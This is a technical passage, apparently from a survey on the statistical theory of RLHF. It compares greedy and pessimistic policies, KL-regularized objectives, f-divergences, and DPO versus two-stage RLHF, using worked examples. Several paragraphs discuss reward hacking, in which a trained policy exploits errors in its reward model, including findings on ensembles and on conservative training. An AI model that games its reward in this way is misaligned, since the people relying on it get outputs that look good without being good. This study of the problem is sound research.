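The greedy policy needs no penalty if the data cover every response it might choose. Its loss is at most ‖Δ‖_A times the coverage of φ_π̂ − φ_π*, so it is at most RΛ_all if every such difference has coverage at most Λ_all. The pessimistic policy's loss is at most 2RΛ, where Λ is the coverage of the best policy relative to the reference. Pessimism has the better guarantee only if Λ_all is more than 2Λ.

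A clear winner for each prompt makes the greedy policy better still. Suppose the best response is ahead of every alternative by at least m in true reward. The greedy policy can then choose wrongly only if the norm error reaches m/Λ_all. When the data leave no relevant direction uncovered, we can set λ to 0 and solve the explicit error bound for δ, which shows that the probability of any wrong choice is at most

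exp( d − nγ²m²/(3Λ_all²) ).

This falls exponentially once n exceeds 3dΛ_all²/(γ²m²), although that threshold can be very large when there are thousands of features. The exponential decay is consistent with the lower bound of order √(d/n), because the margins in the lower bound's construction shrink as n grows.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves a similar result for more general rewards when the compared responses come from the reference policy. The expected loss from choosing the top-rated response falls exponentially in n, so reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. However, the theorem requires a margin under every candidate reward, not just the true one. This excludes the usual ball of linear rewards, because moving θ continuously from a reward that favors one response to one that favors another passes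 through a tie.

Kang's sampling assumption also rules out the failure above, where y₂ and y₃ are compared only once however large n is. If they were compared 50 times, y₂ would have less than a 0.25% chance of winning at least half the comparisons. A few dozen well-chosen labels would therefore protect the greedy policy about as well as pessimism does.

### What pessimism costs

The explicit R makes the penalty far too large in practice. In the four-response example with y₃ as the reference, the pessimistic policy chooses y₄ only once R falls below about 0.1, which takes about 150 million comparisons. With a one-sided 95% confidence bound from the large-sample formula, it typically chooses y₄ after about 1,100 comparisons.

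Liu, Lu and Sun use such a large-sample bound for best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Their proof requires the bound to hold for whichever response wins, not just for one chosen in advance. With 64 candidates, dividing the 5% error probability among them raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.64 to about 3.2. This increase is small compared with the explicit R, but the normal approximation is unreliable where labels are scarce.

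**The optimization.** The penalty depends on the average over all prompts, so the responses cannot be chosen one prompt at a time. With 100 prompts and 10 responses to each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. If the policy may randomize, Ĵ is concave and can be maximized in steps. Let u = φ_π − φ_ref for the current policy. The weights in the confidence set that are worst for it are

θ̂ − R · A⁻¹u/‖u‖_{A⁻¹}.

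Each step moves the policy slightly towards the greedy policy for those weights, then recomputes the weights. For a language model, each step would be a reinforcement learning run.

A simpler rule penalizes each response separately, using the coverage of its difference from a reference response to the same prompt. The same proof applies prompt by prompt, but the bound then averages these coverages over prompts instead of using the coverage of the average difference. If there are S equally likely and equally well-covered prompts that share no features, as in a simple version of the lower-bound construction, this makes the coverage term √S times larger.

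Pessimism is even harder to apply when people judge single steps of a longer task by where those steps will lead. Zhu and colleagues point out that these comparisons give a confidence bound on the value of taking a step and then following the best policy, but pessimism requires a bound on the value of every candidate policy.

**Excess caution.** A pessimistic policy is unlikely to choose a response that is better than the reference but poorly covered. In the earlier sample-size calculation, with 4,096 features and L = B = 1, R fell to 0.1 only after 112 million comparisons. A typical new pair from the same source then has a coverage of about √4,096 = 64 (with negligible λ), so the penalty is about 0.1 × 64 = 6.4 when the prompt is treated separately. Rewards can differ by at most 2, so the policy would almost never depart from the reference response. Developers who use pessimism therefore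 have to tune the penalty, but held-out comparisons are a poor guide to its size because they cannot reveal poor coverage.

### Approximations for language models

The most direct approximation subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty score from the estimated reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-N sampling, using a score meant to be small for the model's typical responses and large for unusual ones. This protects against reward errors on unusual responses, but it can penalize an unusual response whose reward is well determined.

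*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stays closer to the linear theory. It applies the same Cauchy–Schwarz step to a reward model's hidden features and penalizes responses whose features are far, in the inverse covariance norm, from the average for the fine-tuned starting model. But like the method of Zhang and colleagues, it uses the covariance of individual responses' features rather than the covariance of the feature differences between the responses people compared.

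The disagreement among several reward models can replace the covariance matrix as the measure of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues derive the common ways of combining the models' rewards from one formula, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where E averages over uncertainty about the reward r. The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the worst case as β approaches 0. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. This variance penalty shrinks as 1/n for a well-covered response, whereas the penalty in a confidence bound shrinks as 1/√n.

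An ensemble helps only when the errors that matter differ between its members. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Even the more diverse ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward, because all members share some errors. Linear heads on the same frozen features are especially prone to shared errors. In the politeness example, all the bootstrap refits gave a weight of 0.

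Other methods build the caution into the reward, so they don't need to estimate uncertainty. The offline version of Chen and colleagues' value-incentivized preference optimization adds a term to the usual loss. This term is a multiple of the highest value any policy could achieve under the candidate reward, measured relative to a calibration policy that serves as the reference. Among rewards that fit the labels about equally well, the method therefore selects one under which even the best policy improves little on the calibration policy. The regret theorem they present is for the online version, which reverses the sign of the term to encourage exploration.

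*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it still fits the comparisons but gives its own best-of-N policy the lowest possible score relative to a reference policy. The paper tests this on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often another language model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one, with and without a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty during reinforcement learning.

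| Reward model | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.2% | 40.2% |
| Pessimistic | 40.8% | 36.0% |

Pessimism prevented the collapse that occurred with the ordinary reward when there was no KL penalty, but it did barely better than the ordinary reward with a penalty. The gain was larger in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the true reward was known. The pessimistic reward scored 98.3% without a KL penalty, while the ordinary reward scored 91.8% with one. Pessimism also improved best-of-64 sampling on the summarization task, from 32.0% to 39.2%.

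Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the policy being competed with, but they do not account for ties. In the four-response example, suppose the misleading label occurs and the term that lowers the policy's score outweighs that one label. The fine-tuned reward then has θ₁ = 0, so with enough data on the second weight, y₁ and y₄ tie for the highest estimated reward. Best-of-N sampling may still return y₁ and lose 1. A KL penalty removes this ambiguity by making the optimal policy unique.

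Conservative training on fixed data does not necessarily prevent reward hacking in later online training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed comparisons, with varying pressure to stay close to its starting point, and then adapted it online. Models trained more conservatively in the first stage showed more reward hacking in the second. The single-policy guarantee does not rule this out, because it covers only the policy chosen from the fixed data, not further optimization against an imperfect reward.

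## When the policy is kept close to a reference model

The greedy and pessimistic policies both aim for the highest expected reward. Including the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned starting model, gives the KL-regularized objective

J_β(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

where x is a random prompt and y is the policy's response to it. Suboptimality is then the shortfall in J_β, or the gap for short. For the policy that treats the estimated reward as true, the gap falls like 1/n, while no method can guarantee better than 1/√n without the penalty. However, a small gap can go together with a large loss of reward, and when β is small the faster rate may appear only after a very large number of comparisons.

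### The optimal policy and the cost of missing it

For each prompt, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.5, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by e², or about 7.4. Solving this formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, which is also the starting point of direct preference optimization. Inserting it into the objective for one prompt gives

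E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and averaging over prompts yields

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β · E_x[KL(π ‖ π*)].

This identity is exact and holds for every policy, however the developer trained it.

### Why reward errors enter squared

Let e(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − r(x,y) be the reward error, and let π̂ be the policy that the formula for π* gives when r̂ replaces r. The policies π_t ∝ π_ref exp((r + te)/β) lead from π* at t = 0 to π̂ at t = 1. For one prompt, let ψ(t) be the logarithm of their normalizing constant. Its first derivative is the mean of e under π_t divided by β, and its second derivative is the variance of e divided by β². Therefore

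KL(π̂ ‖ π*) = ψ(0) − ψ(1) + ψ′(1) = ∫₀¹ t ψ″(t) dt.

Since t integrates to 1/2, the mean value theorem gives, for some s between 0 and 1,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = (1/(2β)) · E_x[Var_{y∼π_s}(e(x,y))].

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis on an expansion of this kind. The paper prints it as an equality with 1/β in place of 1/(2β), but with that factor it is only an upper bound. Comparisons cannot reveal a shift that adds the same amount to the estimated reward of every response to a prompt, but such a shift does not affect the bound because it leaves the variance unchanged.

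Suppose a prompt has two responses, the reference policy gives each half the time, β = 0.5, and the first response's reward is higher by 1. The optimal policy gives the first response with probability σ(2), or 0.881. If the estimated difference is 1.2, π̂ gives it with probability 0.917, and the gap is 0.0034. An estimate of 1.4 raises the probability to 0.943 and the gap to 0.011. Doubling the error multiplies the gap by 3.2, a little less than 4, because the variance shrinks as the policy becomes more lopsided. An estimate of 0.6 is also off by 0.4, but the gap is larger, at 0.024.

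The greedy policy would lose no reward in any of these cases, because the better response always has the higher estimate. It loses reward when two responses are so close that the error reverses their order, and the loss is then the full difference in their rewards. The KL-regularized policy changes smoothly with the estimate, and the gradient of J_β is zero at its maximum, so a small error lowers J_β only to second order.

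### The gap for linear rewards

With linear rewards, the error is ⟨Δ, φ(x,y)⟩. Let Σ_π be the covariance of φ(x,y) over the responses that π gives to a single prompt, averaged over prompts. The gap is then

ΔᵀΣ_{π_s}Δ/(2β) ≤ κ‖Δ‖²_A/(2β),

where κ is the smallest number for which vᵀΣ_{π_s}v ≤ κ·vᵀAv in every direction v. The squared norm error falls like 1/n up to the λ term, so the gap does too, and κ measures how well the comparisons cover the variation in the policy's own responses. In large samples the average gap is close to tr(Σ_{π*}𝓘⁻¹)/(2βn), which can also guide the choice of pairs to label.

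If the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from π_ref, Σ_D approaches 2Σ_{π_ref}, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the covariance of one. κ is then about 1/2 as long as the policy stays near the reference. For 140,000 evenly matched comparisons and 4,096 features, the typical norm error was 0.34. With β = 0.5, the gap is about 0.06, and four times as many comparisons would reduce it to about 0.014.

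Poor coverage still matters. In the data set with 990 comparisons of correctness and 10 of length, the fitted length weight was 0.41 instead of −0.5. On a prompt with two equally correct answers that differ by a unit of length, the gap is 0.19 when β = 0.5 and the reference gives each answer half the time. The policy's variance along length can reach 1/4 on this prompt, compared with only 0.01 in the data, so κ can reach 25. If 1% of prompts are like this, as in the data, they add only 0.002 to the average gap.

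The penalty also limits how large κ can be. Let R be the largest possible difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Wu, Yang and colleagues, who take R = 1, point out that every candidate for the optimal policy gives each response between e^(−R/β) and e^(R/β) times its reference probability. Σ_{π_s} is therefore at most e^(R/β) times Σ_{π_ref}, and if the pairs come from π_ref, κ is at most e^(R/β)/2. With R = 1, this limit is about 3.7 for β = 0.5 but about 11,000 for β = 0.1.

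### What happens as β shrinks

The gap in J_β stays bounded as the penalty weakens, even though the second-order bound has a factor of 1/β. Since π̂ maximizes the estimated objective, the gap is at most the mean of e under π̂ minus its mean under π*. If the errors for one prompt span an interval of width w, this first-order bound is at most w. The variance of e is at most w²/4, so the second-order bound is at most w²/(8β), which is smaller than w when w is below 8β. Errors shrink like 1/√n with n comparisons, so halving β means that four times as many comparisons are needed before the second-order bound, which shrinks like 1/n, becomes the better one.

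The worst case for a given error shows exactly how the rate changes. Suppose the reference again gives two responses equally often, the true reward difference is a, and the estimated difference is −a. The gap is then a·tanh(a/(2β)). Quadrupling the number of comparisons would halve the reward difference that an error can reverse, so the table compares a = 0.1 with a = 0.05.

| β | Gap with a = 0.1 | Gap with a = 0.05 | Reduction |
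|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0012 | 4.0 times |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.012 | 3.8 times |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.049 | 2.0 times |

A fourfold reduction from four times the data corresponds to the 1/n rate, and a twofold reduction corresponds to the 1/√n rate. With β = 0.01, the policy is almost greedy and loses nearly the whole difference a.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, locate the crossover for S prompts with A separate responses each, where the learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons. Let C* be the largest ratio of π*(y|x) to π_ref(y|x). Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable gap is SAC*/(βn) when β is above √(SAC*/n), and √(SAC*/n) when β is below it. With one prompt, ten responses, C* = 5 and 5,000 observations, the crossover is at β of about 0.1.

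The lower bound for small β relies on a difference between a weak penalty and no penalty. If several responses tie for the best, a policy without a penalty can choose any one of them, but π* spreads its probability over all of them in proportion to π_ref, however small β is. This keeps C* low even when there are many responses, so the proof of a lower bound for a given C* can use problems with more unknown rewards.

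### From first-order bounds to greedy sampling

Early results for this objective still had the 1/√n rate. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues gave guarantees for pessimism on fixed data and for exploration during data collection, but they used the first-order bound. The table converts the main results into the number of comparisons needed for a gap of ε, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the range of the rewards. Every row except the first has a further factor of log N, where N is the number of candidate rewards.

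| Method | What the comparisons must cover | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism, first-order analysis (2023) | The optimal policy | d/ε² |
| Two rounds of collection (2024) | Every response, in the first round | D²/β² + 1/(βε) |
| Pessimism, second-order analysis (2025) | The optimal policy | D*²/(βε) |
| Greedy (2025) | The reference policy | C_ref · e^(2/β)/(βε) |

For linear rewards, D² is the largest squared coverage of any response, measured from the reference policy's average features for the same prompt. D*² is the average squared coverage under π*, measured the same way. C_ref is the largest ratio of the reference policy's probability of producing a pair to the pair's frequency in the data.

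Zhao, Ye and colleagues collect comparisons in two rounds. They first collect comparisons of responses from π_ref, fit a reward to them and build a policy from that reward. They then collect more comparisons using this policy and refit the reward to all the data. The first round has to reduce every reward error below about β. The policies that matter then differ from one another by at most a constant factor in probability, so the second round covers them all. Coverage is therefore needed only for the first term, which does not depend on ε.

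That term can still be very large. D² is at least of order d, and log N for linear rewards is about 7.6d with the net described earlier. With 4,096 features and β = 0.5, the first round comes to about 500 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors. Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove that when β is below 1/4, any method needs at least order log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) comparisons in the worst case. The 1/ε² term is the unregularized rate, which applies when ε is larger than β.

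**Pessimism.** With a fixed data set, it isn't possible to collect a second round of comparisons. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, recover the 1/n rate by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each response's estimated reward. If the penalized estimate never exceeds the true reward, moving from π* towards π̂ takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore highest at π*, and the gap is at most 1/β times the average squared error at π*. The bound no longer involves the intermediate policy π_s, which is unknown in advance, and requires only that the data cover π*.

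Their lower bound with direct rewards is of order C* log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²), so some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. For comparisons, they state the bound with (C*)² in the second term of the minimum, but their proof supports only C*. In simulations with two responses, averaged over 100 runs, the gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n and was larger when the reference policy covered the optimal policy less well.

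**Greedy sampling.** Wu, Yang and colleagues showed that the policy built directly from the maximum-likelihood estimate also achieves the 1/n rate. They use the limit on probability ratios to pass from π_s back to π_ref, so the data need to cover only the reference policy's pairs, but this step introduces the exponential factor. Even with the printed constants, 1,000 candidate rewards, δ = 5%, C_ref = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound requires about 1.8 million comparisons when β = 0.5 and about 80 trillion when β = 0.1. Their argument includes a factor of e^(1/β) for each response in a pair. The variance formula includes only one such factor, because the limit on κ contains only one, but at β = 0.1 that factor is still e^10, or about 22,000.

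Wu, Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for online learning. In each round, people compare one response from the current policy with one from the reference, and the learner then refits. Regret, the sum of the gaps over T rounds, grows only like log T, again with an exponential factor in 1/β. A gap of 1/t in round t would add up to 9.8 over 10,000 rounds, while a gap of 1/√t would add up to about 199. Earlier algorithms achieved logarithmic regret without the exponential factor by adding an exploration bonus to uncertain responses. In simulations, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the versions with a bonus. The simulations used β = 1, where e^(1/β) is only 2.7, so they provide little evidence about weak penalties.

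### Does the penalty make pessimism unnecessary?

In practice, a KL penalty often works about as well as pessimism. In the summarization experiment by Xu and colleagues, it helped the ordinary reward model about as much as pessimism did. We can expect this when both conditions of the theorem on greedy sampling hold, one on coverage and one on β.

In the earlier example with four responses, a single comparison determines the sign of the first weight. Suppose π_ref gives each response equally often and β = 0.5. When that comparison goes the wrong way, π̂ gives one of the two bad responses about 94% of the time, compared with 12% for π*. The gap is then about 0.9, and it does not shrink as n grows. This is consistent with the theorem, because π_ref gives y₄ a quarter of the time and nobody compared y₄ with anything. The penalty keeps the policy near π_ref, but this does not prevent large errors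 when π_ref gives responses that the comparisons don't cover.

The greedy policy can also fail when every compared pair comes from π_ref. Suppose the reference model gives answer B with probability 0.0001 and answer A otherwise, and that A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. Among 5,000 compared pairs, about one will contain both answers. There is about a 10% chance that exactly one pair contains both and that B wins that comparison. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate then puts B one unit above A, so the greedy policy chooses B.

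With β = 0.5, this error multiplies the odds of B by only 7.4, and the gap is 0.001. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 22,000, so π̂ gives B 69% of the time and the gap is 1.26. Keeping the reference model unchanged would have given a gap of 0.0001. A pessimistic policy would avoid B, because one comparison leaves B's reward very uncertain, and the data cover π* almost perfectly.

Wu, Yang and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. This example shows that at least one factor of e^(1/β) is necessary for the greedy policy. If B has reference probability e^(−1/β), then after e^(1/β)/2 comparisons there is still about a 10% chance of a gap close to 1. In a language model, B would be a whole kind of response, such as answers full of emoji, rather than a single text.

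The penalty protects against errors on responses so rare that they stay rare even when their probability is multiplied by e^(R/β). For more common responses, the developer has to rely on the comparisons. If a kind of response makes up a share q of the reference model's output, it is compared with a different kind in at most about 2qn pairs. Greedy sampling is therefore safe from these errors only if R/β is well below log n.

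A similar logarithm appears in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They study the highest true reward a policy can reach when its divergence from the reference is at most K. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. From M comparisons, no method can gain more than

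σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, this limit stops rising once the divergence K reaches about 13. Optimizing further can lower the true reward by exploiting errors. Linear rewards can do better than this model suggests, because a comparison also gives information about other responses with similar features.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They used its labels on up to 300,000 pairs to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation in the gain and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M. A developer who weakens the penalty as the amount of data grows should therefore do so slowly.

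### A small gap with a large loss of reward

Near π*, J_β is flat because first-order changes in reward and in the penalty cancel, but the expected reward alone is not flat. In the first example, using the estimate of 1.2 lowered J_β by only 0.0034 but raised the expected true reward by 0.036.

The change can also be a large loss. Suppose the reference model gives the better of two answers with probability e^(−10), the rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy gives each answer half the time. Keeping the reference model leaves a gap of only 0.07 but loses half a unit of true reward, because the penalty offsets most of the optimal policy's gain in reward. If β goes to zero and the better answer has probability e^(−1/β) under the reference model, the gap also goes to zero, but the loss remains one half.

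If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the policy's expected reward is at most √(gap/(2β)) below that of π*. So if the gap shrinks like 1/n, this bound guarantees only that the lost reward shrinks like 1/√n.

The optimal policy can also be far worse than the best response. If the reference model gives the better answer with probability 0.001 and β = 0.5, π* gives it only 0.7% of the time. The unchanged reference model then has a gap of 0.002, yet it misses almost the whole unit of reward. In general, if the best response to each prompt has reference probability at least q, the loss of true reward is at most

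β log(1/q) + gap.

This loss shrinks to zero only if β does. If the gap is c/(βn), the best choice of β makes the sum of the gap and the loss 2√(c log(1/q)/n), which is the 1/√n rate again. The faster rate helps a developer who wants to stay near the reference model for its own sake, for instance to preserve fluency or abilities that the reward does not measure. If the penalty is only a precaution against reward errors, the developer should judge the policy by its true reward.

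### Other divergences

The penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref) is known as the reverse KL divergence. It is one of the f-divergences, which average f(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses for some convex function f. The reverse KL has f(u) = u log u. Under suitable conditions, the optimal policy for any such penalty is

π_ref(y|x) · h((r(x,y) − c(x))/β),

where h is the inverse of the derivative f′ and c(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

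Wu, Shi and colleagues extended the online results to this family in 2026. Their first algorithm adds a bonus to uncertain rewards and has regret of order log T, times 1/β and the largest value of h′/h. Their second uses the policy's sensitivity to changes in reward instead of computing a bonus, and reaches a gap of order 1/T. The ratio h′/h is 1 for the reverse KL, but for the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), it is π/π_ref, which can be extremely large.

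In the example with answers A and B, the forward KL policy gives B with probability about 1 − β after the misleading label, however rare B is under the reference model. With β = 0.5, it gives B half the time, while the reverse KL policy gives B 0.07% of the time. The forward divergence is large when a policy stops giving the reference model's usual answers, but it hardly increases when the policy starts giving a rare one.

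*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) uses pessimism to reach a suboptimality gap of ε with on the order of 1/ε samples when the data cover the optimal policy. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) finds that, for bounded rewards, reverse KL has better sample complexity for the suboptimality gap than forward KL.

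The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)²/2, is safer. In the same example with β = 0.1, it lets the probability of B rise at most 11-fold, to 0.11%, whereas the reverse KL let it reach 69%. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that for penalties whose f curves upward at least as fast as α(u − 1)²/2, greedy estimation from the reference policy's responses needs on the order of log N/(αβε) comparisons. This bound has no coverage coefficient or exponential factor, and their lower bound has the same order. But the chi-squared penalty is just as restrictive when the reward model is right. If B really were better than A, the policy would still give B only about once in 900 answers.

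## Two-stage RLHF and direct preference optimization compared

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. If both methods use the same features, DPO returns the same policy as two-stage RLHF, so the error bounds derived so far also apply to DPO. The methods give different results when the reward model and the policy differ in what they can express, or when the developer regularizes, optimizes or samples differently.

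### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. They started from the formula in the previous section that expresses the reward as β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry probability:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) ).

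DPO replaces π* with a trainable policy π and maximizes the likelihood of the observed choices. In their survey, Liu, Shi and Sun describe this as maximum-likelihood estimation in a Bradley–Terry model, with the policy's log-ratios in place of the reward. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward.

A log-linear policy with weights w has π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp⟨w, φ(x,y)⟩. Its normalizing constant cancels too, so the difference between the two implicit rewards is β⟨w, z⟩. The DPO loss is therefore the logistic regression loss ℓ(θ) from the first section with θ = βw, and DPO returns ŵ = θ̂/β. Two-stage RLHF estimates θ̂ and then finds the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(⟨θ̂, φ⟩/β), which has the same weights. This equivalence requires exact optimization, a unique minimizer and matching limits on the parameters. If θ can have norm up to B, w must be allowed a norm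 up to B/β.

Two-stage RLHF and DPO give the same policy on the 1,000 judgments of correctness and length. The fitted reward weights were 2.10 and 0.41, so with β = 0.5 the two-stage policy has weights 4.20 and 0.81. For correctness, DPO maximizes 882 log σ(0.5w₁) + 108 log σ(−0.5w₁), which gives 0.5w₁ = log(882/108), so w₁ is again 4.20. The same calculation for length gives 0.81. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two equally correct answers that differ by one unit of length, both methods produce a policy that picks the longer one 69% of the time. The optimal policy picks it 27% of the time, so DPO gets the sign of the length weight wrong, as two-stage RLHF does.

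### Differences in regularization, optimization and prompts

**Regularization.** A penalty on w is 1/β² times as strong as the same penalty on θ. In the earlier example, a ridge penalty with λ = 0.004 shrank the length weight by 29%. Applied to w, the same penalty shrinks the length weight by 62% when β = 0.5 and by 98% when β = 0.1. An experiment that uses the same weight-decay setting for both methods therefore compares two different estimators.

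**Optimization.** Gradient descent on w with step size η is equivalent to gradient descent on the implied reward parameter βw with step size β²η. With β = 0.1 and equal step sizes, DPO's reward changes 100 times more slowly than the two-stage reward model's, so stopping both runs early leaves DPO's policy closer to the reference model. Multiplying DPO's step size by 1/β² makes the two paths identical. Two-stage RLHF also has a reinforcement learning stage, which can stop short of the best policy for the estimated reward.

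The second stage of RLHF needs no human labels, so it can use extra prompts and new responses sampled from the policy. If the policy can express the weights θ̂/β, this extra data doesn't change the exact solution, because those weights are best for every prompt. The data can affect the solution when the policy can't express them and has to trade off performance on some prompts against others.

Suppose people prefer longer answers by one unit of reward on coding prompts and shorter ones by one unit in casual chat, but the policy has a single length weight for both. Chat makes up 80% of the labelled prompts, while coding makes up 80% of the prompts in deployment. With unlimited labels and β = 0.5, DPO gives the longer of two answers 24% of the time. Two-stage RLHF first fits a reward model with separate length weights, which gets both preferences right. It then optimizes the policy on deployment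 prompts, and the resulting policy gives the longer answer 77% of the time. The average reward in deployment exceeds that of always giving the shorter answer by 0.15 for DPO, 0.30 for a reference model that picks each answer half the time, and 0.46 for two-stage RLHF.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates the gap between two-stage RLHF and direct preference optimization into representation error, which remains even with unlimited labels, and statistical error, which comes from having a limited number of labels.

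Representation error can make DPO worse than no training. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, with unlimited labels, DPO finds the implicit reward whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the compared pairs. If no implicit reward matches the true probabilities, the result depends on how often people compared each pair.

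In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model produces each with probability 1/3. The policy has one weight, w, and produces A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^w, e^(−w) and 1. The implicit rewards are therefore βw, −βw and 0 (up to a constant), so the policy cannot favor both A and B over C. The table shows the results for β = 1 and unlimited labels.

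| Method and comparisons | w | Probability of B, the best response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
| DPO, 98% A against C, 1% each other pair | 0.91 | 10% | 0.85 |
| Two-stage, a separate score for each response, either mix | −1.00 | 66% | 1.42 |

In the third row, nearly all the labels compare A with C, and A wins 73% of those comparisons. DPO raises w to match that rate, which pushes B down. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO does worse than the reference model when more than about 65% of the comparisons are between A and C. Gopalan and colleagues state the result for large β, but here the implicit reward is exactly linear in w, so the failure occurs for every β. It also occurs despite broad coverage, since the reference model gives all three responses equally often.

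The two-stage method does better because its reward model has three separate scores. If the reward model could only learn multiples of (1, −1, 0), it would make the same mistake, and the second stage would return DPO's policy.

### Which model is too limited

Shi and colleagues work out which method has the higher value of J_β, the KL-regularized objective, when each has unlimited labels and exact optimization.

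| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No | Equal if the reward model and the implicit rewards form the same class; otherwise either can win |

Their example for the second row has two good responses with reward 12 and a bad one with reward 0. The bad response's features lie midway between those of the good ones. The reference model gives each response with probability 1/3, and β = 1. Comparing one good response with the bad one pushes the policy's weight up, and comparing the other good response with the bad one pushes it down by the same amount, so DPO leaves the reference model unchanged, with a value of 8.0. Two-stage RLHF can give up one good response to avoid the bad one,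 which raises the value to 9.9 under the paper's limit on the weights. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training, does not help in this example, even with a sampling rule designed to make its loss approximate J_β.

In the third row, the reward model has the limited features instead, and the policy is unrestricted. The fitted reward is the same for all three responses, so the second stage has nothing to optimize, while DPO finds the optimal policy.

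When both models share the same limited features, collecting comparisons online can help. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, the two offline methods reach a value of 15.6 and online DPO reaches 20.3, because the new comparisons come mostly from responses the policy is already likely to produce. The benefit comes from the new data, since refitting the reward model to the same labels would work just as well.

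Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, using a published reward model as the true reward and three random seeds. Two-stage RLHF did better than DPO when it used the exact reward and half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO did better when the policy was fully trainable but only the reward model's head and last block were. DPO also did better when both the policy and the reward model were restricted, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model.

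### Nika and colleagues' bounds for limited labels

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study statistical error when the reward has d_R features and the log-linear policy has d_P. They assume that the policy features can reproduce every reward that is linear in the reward features. (They state this condition for the column spaces of the feature matrices, but it has to be the row spaces.) Up to constants, their bounds on the gap in J_β are

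two-stage: Λ_R √( (d_R + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ),

DPO: Λ_P (d_P + 1)/(βn) + βλΛ_P B_P².

Λ_R and Λ_P are the worst coverage of any unit-length direction in the reward and policy features, respectively, and B_P bounds the norm of the policy weights. If the goal is true reward alone, the KL penalty adds a loss of at most β times the KL divergence of the highest-reward policy from the reference policy.

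The error bounds do not support Nika and colleagues' conclusion that DPO is better when n is much larger than the number of features and two-stage RLHF is better when n is small. With d = 4,096 shared features and n = 140,000 comparisons, and ignoring coverage and constants, the two-stage bound is √(d/n) = 0.17, while the DPO bound is 0.06 with β = 0.5 and 0.29 with β = 0.1. The bound is therefore lower for DPO when β = 0.5 and lower for two-stage RLHF when β = 0.1, although the two methods return the same policy in both cases.

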